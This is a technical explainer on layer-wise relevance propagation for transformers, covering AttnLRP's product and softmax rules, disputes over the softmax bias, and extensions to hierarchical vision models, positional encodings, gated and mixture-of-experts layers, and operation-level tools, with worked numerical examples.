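CP-LRP gives queries and keys no relevance, so it cannot assign relevance to the second "ball" in the earlier prompt for helping a head select "blue". AttnLRP extends the backward pass to this selection step. It uses the ε-rule for linear layers, passes relevance unchanged through activations and treats normalisation as CP-LRP does. It also has one rule for products and another for the softmax.

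### Half for each factor

Attention contains two products, AV and QKᵀ, and the ε-rule alone would double the relevance at each. AttnLRP gives each factor half.

Achtibat and colleagues justify this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Each player gets the amount the payoff rises when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time. Here the factors are the players, and a factor that has not yet joined counts as zero. If the attention weight is 0.5 and the value is 4, the product stays at zero until both have joined, so whichever joins second gets the full 2. Each factor is second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1 on average. With N factors, each gets 1/N of the relevance.

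Deep Taylor decomposition gives the same split. At the actual input, each factor's value times its slope equals the whole product, 2. The two contributions sum to 4, which leaves a bias of −2. Dividing that bias equally reduces each contribution to 1.

For AV, this halves the two ε-rule formulas that caused the doubling. Leaving out the small ε in the denominator, they become

R(Aᵢⱼ) = Σₚ AᵢⱼVⱼₚ / (2Oᵢₚ) · Rᵢₚ

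R(Vⱼₚ) = Σᵢ AᵢⱼVⱼₚ / (2Oᵢₚ) · Rᵢₚ

The relevance of the weights and values now adds up to exactly that of the output. Arras and colleagues point out that researchers had already used a similar rule for LSTMs, recurrent networks in which gates multiply signals.

The Shapley argument covers only one product at a time. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result for three factors depends on how a program groups them. Computing 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4 gives the factors relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as 2 × (3 × 4) gives 12, 6 and 6. Each factor's Shapley value for the whole product would be 8, and setting any one factor to zero lowers the output by 24.

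You et al. tested this on linear attention, which has no softmax, so QKᵀV can be computed in either order. They built two networks for handwritten digits with the same weights but different orders of multiplication. Although the networks compute the same function, their AttnLRP heatmaps had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, gave identical heatmaps for both networks. But these heatmaps were not accurate, as their correlation with the effect of removing single pixels was −0.37. The same correlation for AttnLRP was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

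Standard attention applies a softmax to QKᵀ before multiplying by V, so this regrouping is impossible. The order of operations still determines how relevance is split. The value gets half, and the query and key share whatever passes through the softmax. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) instead give the query, key and value a third each when tracing a logit back through a language model. They report that their results are stable across such choices.

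### The softmax rule

Let xᵢ be the raw scores in one row of attention and Aᵢ the resulting weights. AttnLRP approximates the softmax at the actual scores by a linear function plus a bias. Raising xᵢ slightly raises its own weight at the rate Aᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) and lowers every other weight Aⱼ at the rate AᵢAⱼ. A score's contribution to a weight is its value times this slope. As a fraction of the weight, the contribution is xᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) for its own weight and −xᵢAᵢ for any other. Multiplying these fractions by the relevance of the weights and adding them up gives

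R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σⱼ R(Aⱼ))

If the row's total relevance is positive, the bracket is positive for a token whose share of that relevance exceeds its share of the attention.

For example, scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has relevance 0, the first score gets 1 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.269 and the second gets 0. The bias absorbs the other 0.731, which never reaches the heatmap. Arras and colleagues prove that the rule is the same as applying Gradient×Input to this one layer.

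The relevance of the scores then passes to the queries and keys. A score is a sum of terms cᵢⱼᵣ = QᵢᵣKⱼᵣ/√d, one for each coordinate r, and the product rule applies again:

R(Qᵢᵣ) = Σⱼ cᵢⱼᵣ / (2xᵢⱼ) · R(xᵢⱼ)

R(Kⱼᵣ) = Σᵢ cᵢⱼᵣ / (2xᵢⱼ) · R(xᵢⱼ)

### One row from output to keys

The earlier row with scores of 0.405 and 0 shows the whole path. Its values are 5 and 0, and its output of 3 has a relevance of 3.

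| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.405 | 0 | |
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Contribution to the output | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Relevance of the value | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Relevance of the attention weight | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Relevance of the raw score | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Relevance of the key | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

The query gets the remaining 0.12, which goes to the attending token. Values, keys and query together receive 1.74 of the original 3, and the softmax bias absorbs 1.26. CP-LRP would assign all 3 to the values, while plain Gradient×Input would assign 3 to the values and another 0.97 to the query and keys.

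The rule also accounts for competition between tokens, which the product of attention and gradient leaves out. If the two values are swapped, the output is 2 and all of it comes from token 2. The relevance of the weights is then 0 and 1, and the relevance of the first score is 0.405 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24. This is negative because token 1 adds nothing to the output, while its score lowers the attention weight on token 2.

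In the prompt about the ball, relevance can now flow from the attention weight on "blue" into the query at the last position. From there it can continue down to the heads that brought information about "ball" to that position, and through them to the word itself.

Halving compounds in deep models. Content that travels through the values loses half of its relevance in every attention block, while the skip connection does not halve relevance. Suppose CP-LRP gives 0.4 to a token whose content passed through one attention block and 0.5 to a token whose content passed through two. Along the value path alone, AttnLRP gives them 0.2 and 0.125, which reverses their order. Relevance that arrives through queries and keys may make up the difference, but the rules don't guarantee this.

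### The dispute over a bias

The softmax rule does not conserve relevance among the scores, and researchers disagree about whether it should. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Ali and colleagues insist on strict conservation and hold that a linear decomposition of a non-linear function should normally have no bias term. Achtibat and colleagues agree for operations such as a matrix product or RMSNorm, where an input of zero gives an output of zero. But when all N scores are zero, the softmax still gives every token a weight of 1/N, which no score can have caused. They therefore treat this default as a built-in bias that should receive a share of the relevance.

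In the example with scores of 1 and 0, the default weight of 0.5 is 68% of the actual weight of 0.731, and the bias absorbs 73% of the relevance, so the argument fits this case fairly well.

Strict conservation also brings back the instability caused by giving relevance to an input of zero. For example, dividing the bias's share of 0.731 equally would give the second score a relevance of 0.366, even though that score is zero. Passing relevance through the softmax unchanged can cause the same problem.

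AttnLRP avoids this because each score's relevance contains the score as a factor, which cancels the later division by the score. In the earlier example, a score of 0.01 was the sum of two query-key terms, 1 and −0.99, and passing on a relevance of 0.2 unchanged gave these terms 20 and −19.8. If the bracket in the softmax rule is 0.1, the score receives a relevance of only 0.001. Dividing this by 0.01 and multiplying by each term gives 0.1 and −0.099. AttnLRP then splits each term's relevance equally between the query and the key.

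The scores near 10¹⁵ mentioned earlier come from a comparison of four softmax treatments that Achtibat and colleagues ran on the language model Llama 2-7b. The prompt contained part of the Wikipedia article on Mount Everest and asked how high an expedition had climbed in 1922. They used each treatment to explain why the model correctly predicted "3" as the token after "8,". For the two older treatments, they kept AttnLRP's rules in all the other layers, so the difference from AttnLRP comes from the softmax rule alone.

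| Treatment of the softmax | Range of scores | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance passes unchanged | About −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ | Resembles random noise |
| Bias divided equally among the scores | About −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ | Resembles random noise |
| Attention weights constant (CP-LRP) | −4 to 4 | Strong focus on the start-of-text marker, some background noise |
| Bias absorbs its share (AttnLRP) | −4 to 4 | Correct answer token ranks highest |

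The explosion is strong evidence against the first two treatments, since no useful heatmap has scores of 10¹⁵ for an ordinary logit. The comparison between CP-LRP and AttnLRP is weaker evidence because it covers only one prompt, and a heatmap that highlights the right answer does not necessarily reflect how the model found it. Achtibat and colleagues note that the model attends to many tokens, so an accurate heatmap should highlight more than the answer.

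Later users of AttnLRP have left the bias term out of their heatmaps. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) justifies this by arguing that a bias carries no input-specific information and can be treated as a constant. This is true of a linear layer's bias, which is a fixed parameter, but the softmax has no such parameter, and the amount of relevance its bias term absorbs changes with every row of scores.

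### A shift that the model ignores

Adding the same number to every score in a row has no effect on the softmax. The scores (2, 1) give the same weights as (1, 0), and the model's output is identical. The relevance of the scores is not. With a relevance of 1 on the first weight and 0 on the second, the rule gives:

| Raw scores | Relevance of first score | Relevance of second score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
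| (0, −1) | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | 0 | 0.269 |
| (2, 1) | 0.538 | −0.269 | 0.269 |
| (11, 10) | 2.958 | −2.689 | 0.269 |

The sum stays the same because the brackets in the softmax rule add up to zero over a row. Shifting the scores therefore doesn't change the bias's share, but it can move any amount of relevance between tokens. In the first row of the table, all the relevance goes to the token whose weight had no relevance. For image models, Achtibat and colleagues also offer a version of the rule that counts only positive contributions. Its result also depends on the shift, since it gives (0.269, 0) for the scores (1, 0) and (0.424, 0) for (2, 1).

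In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed that adding a constant to the input data can change many kinds of heatmap even when it makes no difference to the model. They proposed that no such change should affect a heatmap. Achtibat and colleagues do not address this when they derive the softmax rule, and You and colleagues criticize the rule for other errors.

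A common shift can easily arise in a real model because many attention layers add a learned bias to every key, which changes all the scores in a row by the same amount. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that this bias has no effect on the attention function, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calls the underlying property of the softmax well known. Two models could therefore differ only in their key biases, behave identically and still have different relevance at their attention scores.

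In this case the difference disappears before it reaches the tokens. For example, if the query is 1 and the keys are 1 and 0, a key bias of 1 raises the keys to 2 and 1, so the scores are (2, 1). Their relevances are 0.538 and −0.269, and the keys get half of each, 0.269 and −0.134. Half of the first key comes from its token and half from the bias, so the token gets 0.134. The second key comes entirely from the bias, so its token gets nothing. The query gets 0.134. Without the key bias, the two tokens and the query would get the same amounts. This holds for any key bias as long as the bias keeps its own share under the ε-rule, but not if that share is spread over the inputs.

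A shift that comes from the tokens themselves does not cancel. If all the token vectors share a component, it can raise every score in a row equally. With keys of 2 and 1 that come entirely from the tokens, the tokens receive relevance of 0.269 and −0.134. The shared component does not affect the attention weights, but it adds 0.134 to the first token's relevance and subtracts 0.134 from the second's.

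No rule for assigning relevance to the scores can be independent of their zero point and keep AttnLRP's guarantee of stability. The guarantee requires a score of zero to get zero relevance, and adding a suitable constant to the whole row can make any score zero. A rule unaffected by such shifts would therefore have to give every score zero relevance, as CP-LRP does. To get relevance for queries and keys, a method must either depend on the zero point of the scores or protect against division by small numbers in some other way.

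Other methods avoid the problem by using differences within a row. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) look for the earlier components that cause a head to attend to a particular token. They count a contribution as important only if it raises that token's score relative to the competing tokens, so a contribution that raises every score equally gets no credit. They rank contributions by applying Integrated Gradients to the attention weight, then remove them, highest-ranked first, until the weight falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues similarly measure how strongly a component influences a head by the standard deviation of its contributions across the row, which is zero for a constant shift. Both measures explain where a head attends, but neither by itself gives the share of a logit due to each token.

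### When the softmax saturates

If one score is far above the rest, its weight is close to 1 and small changes in the scores barely affect it. With scores of 5 and 0, the first weight is 0.993. If that weight has a relevance of 1, the first score receives only 5 × 0.007 = 0.033, and the bias absorbs the other 97%. The default weight of 0.5 accounts for only about half of the actual weight. The rest of the bias is mostly error in the linear approximation, which the argument about a default of 1/N does not justify. Averaging the slopes as the scores grow from zero would attribute about half of the weight to the scores.

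Achtibat and colleagues point out that the product rule limits the effect of softmax saturation inside attention, because half the relevance still goes to the values. The head's contribution to the heatmap then looks like CP-LRP's at half the size. A softmax at the classification output has no value path beside it, so saturation there could stop the relevance altogether. They therefore suggest explaining such an output at a higher temperature, by dividing the scores by a number greater than 1 before the softmax. They did not test this, and their experiments start from logits.

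The relevance lost inside attention still matters for explaining why a head selects a token. A head that puts 99% of its attention on "blue" passes very little relevance to "ball", although replacing "ball" would redirect that attention. So the more a head concentrates its attention on one token, the less relevance AttnLRP tends to assign to whatever caused the selection.

In long texts the rule can also err in the other direction. Suppose one of 1,000 tokens has a score of 5 and the rest have scores of zero. Its weight is 0.129. If that weight has a relevance of 1, the score receives a relevance of 5 × 0.871 = 4.35, and the bias has to take −3.35 to balance the sum. These numbers are far from 10¹⁵, but they mean that the bias can add relevance as well as absorb it.

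You and colleagues identify two errors in the softmax step. One arises when scores are large but similar. Attention then looks uniform, and the local slopes are a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. The other arises when attention is uniform by the softmax's default rather than because of evidence in the input. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over the tokens. This second objection does not fit the softmax rule itself when the scores are zero, because every score then gets zero relevance. It applies better to the half of the relevance that goes to the values, which both AttnLRP and CP-LRP distribute according to the attention weights.

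Their experiments on BERT support the broader worry. Holding the attention weights constant brought the scores closer to the effect of removing single tokens, with the largest improvement in the middle and later layers. In the earlier layers, AttnLRP's treatment could be better. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) also keeps the weights fixed and describes its heatmaps as explaining the model given the attention pattern it produced. When the full gradient passed through attention instead, the method located objects less well in a ViT. That variant differs from AttnLRP, but including the selection step again made the heatmap worse.

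### Relevance for hidden neurons

The backward pass assigns relevance to every neuron on its way to the input, so it can also be used to rank neurons. Achtibat and colleagues tried this on Phi-1.5, a small language model, which predicted "Arctic" when given a prompt about where the ice bear lives. They ranked the neurons at the activation function of each MLP by their relevance to that prediction. Beyond the first three layers, most of the top neurons were in the middle of the network, and neuron 3948 in layer 17 stood out.

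They used two methods to find out what this neuron represents. First, they searched a collection of Wikipedia summaries for the sentences that activated it most, then ran AttnLRP from the neuron instead of from the logit to see which words contributed to the activation. The sentences were about cold weather. Second, they compared the vector that the neuron adds to the skip path with the output weights for each word in the vocabulary. The vector most strongly promoted words such as "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". This comparison ignores how later layers change the vector, but its result agrees with the first.

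Changing neuron activations while the model was running changed what it wrote. For a prompt about children who love to eat sugar, the most relevant neuron was 5687 in layer 18, which promotes words about sweets. With neuron 3948 switched off and neuron 5687 strongly amplified, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying neuron 4104 in layer 17, which responds to dryness and sand, changed the answer to "desert".

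The intervention shows that these neurons can steer the output in the direction their descriptions suggest. It is weaker evidence that neuron 3948 was responsible for the original answer, "Arctic". The candy example switches one neuron off and amplifies another, and the amplified neuron may have been enough to change the answer by itself. Strong amplification can also push a neuron well beyond its usual range, where its effect may differ from its normal effect. A more direct test would switch off only neuron 3948 and compare the drop in the "Arctic" logit with the drop from switching off other equally active neurons.

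The ice bear example also does not test the softmax rule, because its neurons are in MLPs, and CP-LRP assigns relevance to MLP neurons too. Only AttnLRP can rank neurons in the query and key layers, but the experiment did not rank those. Comparing the two methods' rankings on the same prompt would show whether passing relevance through the softmax changes which neurons rank highest.

High relevance on a single prompt may also be unrelated to the prompt's subject. Chen and colleagues used their own method of tracing credit to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Components in the first layer got high credit on every prompt, including control prompts with the task removed. Credit for components that earlier experiments had linked to the task fell sharply on the control prompts. A similar control for neuron 3948 would be a sentence of the same form about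 an animal from a warm region.

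## Extending the rules to other architectures

The rules described so far cover a plain stack of attention heads, MLPs, normalisation layers and skip connections, but not the operations that many models add. Even a standard vision transformer needs an adjustment, because the ε-rule gives noisy heatmaps for images.

### Noise in image heatmaps

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise to gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradient can change so erratically between similar inputs that it looks random. LRP is susceptible because the ε-rule passes relevance through a linear layer just as Gradient×Input does. They found no visible noise in language models and suspect that these models are more robust because text is discrete.

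Neurons whose contributions nearly cancel make the problem worse. In the earlier example, contributions of 2 and −1.99 turned a relevance of 1 into 200 and −199. If the second contribution were −1.98, the scores would be only half as large. The γ-rule dampens such swings by strengthening the contributions that share the output's sign. With zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ for the contribution of input i and a positive output zⱼ, the rule is

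Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γΣₖzₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

where γ is a positive constant and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. If the output is negative, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead.

| γ | Contributions 2 and −0.5, relevance 1.5 | Contributions 2 and −1.99, relevance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ε-rule) | 2 and −0.5 | 200 and −199 |
| 0.05 | 1.97 and −0.47 | 19.1 and −18.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 and −0.38 | 4.9 and −3.9 |
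| 130 | 1.503 and −0.003 | 1.01 and −0.01 |
| Infinite (z⁺-rule) | 1.5 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

A small γ barely affects the ordinary neuron but strongly dampens the unstable one. It also conserves the total relevance, whereas an ε of 0.1 dampened the same neuron by absorbing 91% of the relevance.

As γ grows, the rule approaches the z⁺-rule for neurons with positive outputs. The z⁺-rule splits relevance among positive contributions only, and both the 2020 translation study and Transformer Attribution used it. It removes the swings completely, but an input that lowers a neuron's output gets no relevance from that neuron. For a neuron with a negative output, an infinite γ keeps only the negative contributions.

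The theory does not determine how much negative evidence to give up for a cleaner map, so γ has to be chosen by search. Achtibat and colleagues tried several rules and γ values on each type of layer in a ViT. The best combination used γ = 0.25 for the patch-embedding convolution, γ = 0.05 for linear layers outside attention, and the ε-rule for the projections inside attention. These settings more than doubled CP-LRP's deletion-test score on the base-size ViT. Achtibat and colleagues found the same values for two larger ViTs but warn that other models may need different ones.

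Settings can differ widely even for the same architecture. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) used γ = 130 for the convolution of a base-size ViT, which is practically the z⁺-rule, and γ = 0.001 for its linear layers, which is practically the ε-rule. They measured fidelity with a different filler and removed whole patches instead of pixels, which may favour other values.

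Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) point out in *DAVE* that patch embeddings and attention routing often leave structured artifacts in pixel-level maps, so many methods give only one score per patch. *DAVE* instead decomposes the gradient with respect to the input and isolates components that are stable and locally equivariant, meaning they move with the image when it shifts slightly.

### Vision models that change resolution

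A standard ViT keeps the same grid of patches from the first layer to the last, while hierarchical models shrink the grid in later layers. Swin, for example, limits attention to small windows and merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring tokens into one between stages. PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before attention, and EfficientViT replaces softmax attention with linear attention.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found no published relevance rules for the steps that reduce resolution. A program without a rule for a step falls back on the ordinary gradient. This is harmless when the step only rearranges numbers, but at a normalisation layer it makes the relevance sum to almost zero, as it does under plain Gradient×Input. They measured the effect on 100 images by dividing the pixels' total relevance by the logit, so a ratio of 1 means exact conservation.

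| Model | AttnLRP without new rules | HiLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.16 |

The zeros may be due as much to software as to missing theory. AttnLRP already has a rule for LayerNorm, but the model library that Nishankar and colleagues used defines its own variants of this layer. A program that changes only the parent class misses these variants without giving an error message. HiLRP therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if one runs without its rule.

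A heatmap that sums to zero contains positive and negative scores that cancel out. For every model in the table, the highest score still fell on the object in at least 80% of images, so testing location alone would not reveal the problem.

HiLRP avoids writing a new rule for each architecture by sorting operations into four types:

| Type of operation | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections, pooling, strided convolution | γ-rule |
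| Product of two activations | QKᵀ, AV | One factor constant |
| Normalisation or gate | LayerNorm, softmax | Denominator or gate constant |
| Rearrangement | Splitting into windows, shifting, concatenating | Relevance moves with the numbers |

If all of a new model's operations belong to one of the four types, extending the rules to it only requires labeling each module, because conservation at each step carries over to the whole network.

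A patch-merging layer joins the vectors of four neighbouring tokens into one long vector, may normalise it, and multiplies it by a learned matrix. Suppose the four tokens have single values of 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the weights are 1, 0.5, −1 and 0. The contributions are then 1, 1, −1 and 0, and the merged token has a value of 1. If its relevance is also 1, the z⁺-rule gives the four tokens 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. HiLRP derives its merging rule in the z⁺ form but runs it with γ = 0.25, which gives 0.83, 0.83, −0.67 and 0. Each score then returns to its token's position on the finer grid.

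The same calculation covers a strided convolution, which computes one output from each small neighbourhood of tokens. When neighbourhoods overlap, a token's relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives from every output computed from it.

HiLRP's version of the γ-rule strengthens positive weights regardless of the output's sign. As printed, this can bring back the instability the rule is supposed to remove. If two positive inputs contribute 2 and −2.5, strengthening the first by a quarter makes the denominator zero, apart from a stabiliser of one millionth. In Achtibat and colleagues' version, the sign of the output determines which contributions to strengthen, so it cannot fail this way.

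HiLRP treats the attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does. With AttnLRP's softmax rule, only 29% of the relevance remained, compared with 82% with constant weights. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the softmax rule sharpens the heatmap without properly decomposing the logit. Achtibat and colleagues would attribute the missing relevance to the softmax's own bias. The softmax rule also located objects better on a standard ViT, so the choice depends on whether the scores need to add up to the logit.

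HiLRP's individual rules conserve relevance almost exactly when checked with a high-precision reference program, but on the trained models the pixels receive between 13% and 77% of the logit. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the deviation to the γ-rule in the patch embedding and early convolutions. That explanation seems incomplete, because their formula conserves the total relevance for any γ, apart from the effect of the stabiliser. On EfficientViT-B2, the sum of the pixel scores also grows sharply as γ approaches zero. The method prevents a total collapse, but a pixel's score is not yet a reliable measure of its share of the logit.

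HiLRP's maps follow the image when it moves. Swin's windows are fixed to the frame, so even a shift by a whole number of windows slightly changes what the model computes. After such shifts, HiLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with the original maps shifted by the same amount, while gradient maps had 0.41 to 0.61.

The backward pass can also start from a number other than a class logit, such as CLIP's score for how well a caption fits an image, which is the cosine between their two vectors. A cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, so HiLRP holds those lengths constant to stop the relevance from collapsing, as it does for LayerNorm. With the caption "a photo of a koala", more positive relevance fell on the animal than with a caption about a car. Nishankar and colleagues offer this only as an illustration.

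Some models do not fit the four types. MobileViT-v2 normalises over the whole image, which makes every location depend on all the others. Among the hierarchical models, HiLRP scored lowest at locating objects on this one. Holding the image-wide mean constant made localisation worse and did not improve conservation. State-space models, which mix tokens through a recurrence instead of attention, would need a fifth rule.

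### Relevance for position

Attention alone does not account for token order, so every transformer needs some encoding of position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier relevance methods omit this encoding and lose part of the explanation.

The loss is easiest to see in models such as ViT, which add a learned position vector P to the token's own vector E and feed the sum into the first layer. If an entry of E is 3 and the matching entry of P is 1, the ε-rule splits a relevance of 2 into 1.5 for the token and 0.5 for the position. A heatmap that keeps only the token's part no longer sums to the logit. In three sizes of the image classifier DeiT, position received between 9% and 22% of the relevance.

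This argument applies when relevance propagates from the sum of the token and position embeddings back to the pixels or word vectors. A heatmap that stops at the sum already includes the relevance of both embeddings, because they occupy the same place in the sequence.

Bakish and colleagues add the two parts but count only positive entries. This clipping breaks conservation again. For example, entries with relevance 3 and −1 sum to 2, but the clipped score is 3. Their proof of conservation covers the totals before clipping.

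For DeiT, they compared their maps with AttnLRP's on ImageNet:

| DeiT size | Relevance assigned to position | Area between deletion curves, AttnLRP | Area with positional relevance | Overlap with object masks (mIoU), AttnLRP | Overlap with positional relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16.8% | 41.0 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Small | 22.4% | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 51.7 |
| Base | 9.2% | 41.4 | 45.1 | 50.1 | 51.4 |

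Both measures improve at every size, but the gain does not rise and fall with the amount of relevance assigned to position. AttnLRP was not tested with the same clipping, so clipping may account for part of the improvement.

Llama models use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between them. Bakish and colleagues treat the rotation as one factor of a product and give it half of the relevance. In the worked example of the softmax rule, the first key and the query each received 0.12. If both had been rotated, 0.06 from each would go to the position and 0.06 would continue to the token. Every layer has its own rotation, so the method adds up a token's positional relevance over all layers.

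With rotary encodings, relevance is conserved even without a separate score for position. A rotation by a known angle is a linear map with fixed weights, so the ordinary rule passes all the relevance on to the token. Nishankar and colleagues treat rotary encodings this way. The argument for a separate positional score therefore depends on whether it makes the heatmaps more faithful.

Bakish and colleagues construct a model to show that the ordinary rules can fail. It uses ALiBi, an encoding that adds a distance term to each attention score. The query, key and value weights are all zero, and each value vector is a constant bias. The ordinary rules give every token zero relevance, even though the distance term determines the output. But the example omits the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights would sum to one, and since every value vector is the same, the output would equal that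 constant regardless of the tokens' positions.

Their rule for ALiBi also divides the relevance of the distance i − j between the two position numbers, so the shares depend on the tokens' absolute positions. For tokens 3 and 2, applying the ε-rule consistently gives shares of 3 and −2 times that relevance. For tokens 103 and 102, the shares are 103 and −102 times the relevance, although the distance is the same. The printed formula also omits the minus sign, so its shares do not sum to one. None of the experiments test this rule.

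For rotary encodings, they used the activation task, which restores the highest-ranked tokens first:

| Area under the activation curve (higher is better) | AttnLRP | Positional relevance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| Llama 3-8B, multiple-choice questions | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3-8B, next word on Wikipedia | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |

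Positional relevance alone performs about as well as AttnLRP. Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries a strong signal that earlier methods missed. However, the rule assigns half of the relevance to the rotation whatever its angle, even at position zero, where the rotation changes nothing. The positional map in effect records how much relevance reached each token's queries and keys in every layer. It may help rank tokens without showing how much the prediction depends on their positions.

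The score also depends on how the method adds up the layers. Without separate positive totals for each layer, the score on film reviews fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Positional relevance alone therefore did not improve this score.

### Gated and expert layers

Llama models also replace the ordinary MLP with a gated one. It computes two linear maps of the same vector x and multiplies them entry by entry, after passing one of them through SiLU, a smooth activation similar to GELU:

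SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x

The first factor, SiLU(W₁x), acts as a gate that determines how much of the second, W₂x, passes through. AttnLRP handles this product with its existing rules. It gives each factor half of the product's relevance, passes the gate's half through SiLU with the identity rule, and propagates both halves back to x with the ε-rule. If W₁x is 2 and W₂x is 3, the gate is 1.76 and the product is 5.28. If the product's relevance is also 5.28, each factor gets 2.64.

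Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated layers, but Achtibat and colleagues extend CP-LRP to them by holding the gate constant, so the second factor gets all 5.28 of the relevance. As in attention, this ignores how words affect selection. A word that opened the gate without adding anything to the second factor would get no relevance from this layer.

Mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral 8x7B, have several MLPs, called experts, in each layer. A small linear layer, the router, scores the experts for each token, and the model runs only the highest-scoring ones. It then adds their outputs, weighted by a softmax of the scores. AttnLRP first splits the relevance of this sum among the experts in proportion to their contributions. It then splits each expert's share equally between the expert and its weight, and applies the softmax rule to the weights.

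| Quantity | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router score | 1 | 0 | |
| Weight after softmax | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 |
| Expert's output | 4 | 2 | |
| Contribution to the layer's output | 2.92 | 0.54 | 3.46 |
| Relevance of the expert | 1.46 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Relevance of the weight | 1.46 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Relevance of the router score | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The softmax bias absorbs 1.53, or 44% of the layer's relevance. CP-LRP holds the weights constant and passes all 3.46 to the experts. Neither method explains why the router left out the other experts, because those experts are not in the sum and slightly raising a rejected expert's score has no effect unless the router then selects it.

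Achtibat and colleagues tested the rules by applying CP-LRP to every layer, then switching one type of layer at a time to AttnLRP. The table gives the area between the deletion curves for Llama 2 and, for the two question-answering models, the proportion of questions for which the highest-ranked token belonged to the correct answer.

| Rules | Llama 2-7B, film reviews | Llama 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Flan-T5-XL, questions |
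|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP in all layers | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Also in gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 | – |
| Also in routing | – | – | 0.96 | – |

On Llama 2, the gated MLPs account for about half of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP. On Mixtral, routing adds 18 percentage points, almost as much as attention. Much of the gap in these models therefore comes from layers that CP-LRP's original paper did not cover. In the routing layer, the rule that loses relevance to a bias does better than the one that keeps it all, so conserving more relevance does not always give a better ranking.

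The individual gains could change if the layers were switched in a different order, because each gain was measured with the earlier switches already in place. The evidence for the Mixtral result is also weaker than for the Llama results, because the Mixtral test scores a heatmap only on whether it points to the answer.

### Rules for single tensor operations

Most LRP programs attach their rules to a model's modules, such as a LayerNorm or an attention block. AttnLRP's software needs a modified copy of each supported model. Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP instead attaches rules to basic tensor operations, such as addition, matrix multiplication and reshaping. It follows the computation graph that PyTorch records during the forward pass for calculating gradients. It therefore works on any model built from operations with known rules, without changes to the model's code.

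The graph does not always contain the numbers that LRP needs. The gradient of a sum a + b is 1 for each term, so PyTorch doesn't store a and b, but a relevance rule needs both to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise. Suppose the sum is 3 + 1 with a relevance of 4, and the 3 came from a matrix multiplication followed by a reshape. The program follows the graph past the reshape to the multiplication, which did store its inputs. It recomputes the 3, repeats the reshape and records the result. It recovers the 1 in the same way, then divides the relevance and sends each part down the path it has already searched.

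Skip connections can stall this search. To divide relevance at the addition, the program needs the value on the skip path, which comes from an operation below the block. It normally visits that operation only after relevance has reached it through the block, but the block receives none until the addition has been processed. DynamicLRP breaks the deadlock by searching ahead for the missing value before any relevance arrives.

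With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of 31,465 graph nodes in 15 models, or 99.92%. The counts for the individual models add up to only 30,865 nodes, but coverage is 99.92% with either total. The models include image classifiers, language models, the speech recogniser Whisper and the state-space model Mamba. Of the 25 nodes without a rule, 24 were a variant of the split operation in Mamba, and the other was a weight normalisation step in a speech model.

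An operation is covered if the program has a rule for it. Even with high coverage, no relevance reaches the input if all of it has to pass through one uncovered node. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the rules are good. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias describe splitting relevance by absolute size, which has the same flaw here as at skip connections in earlier methods.

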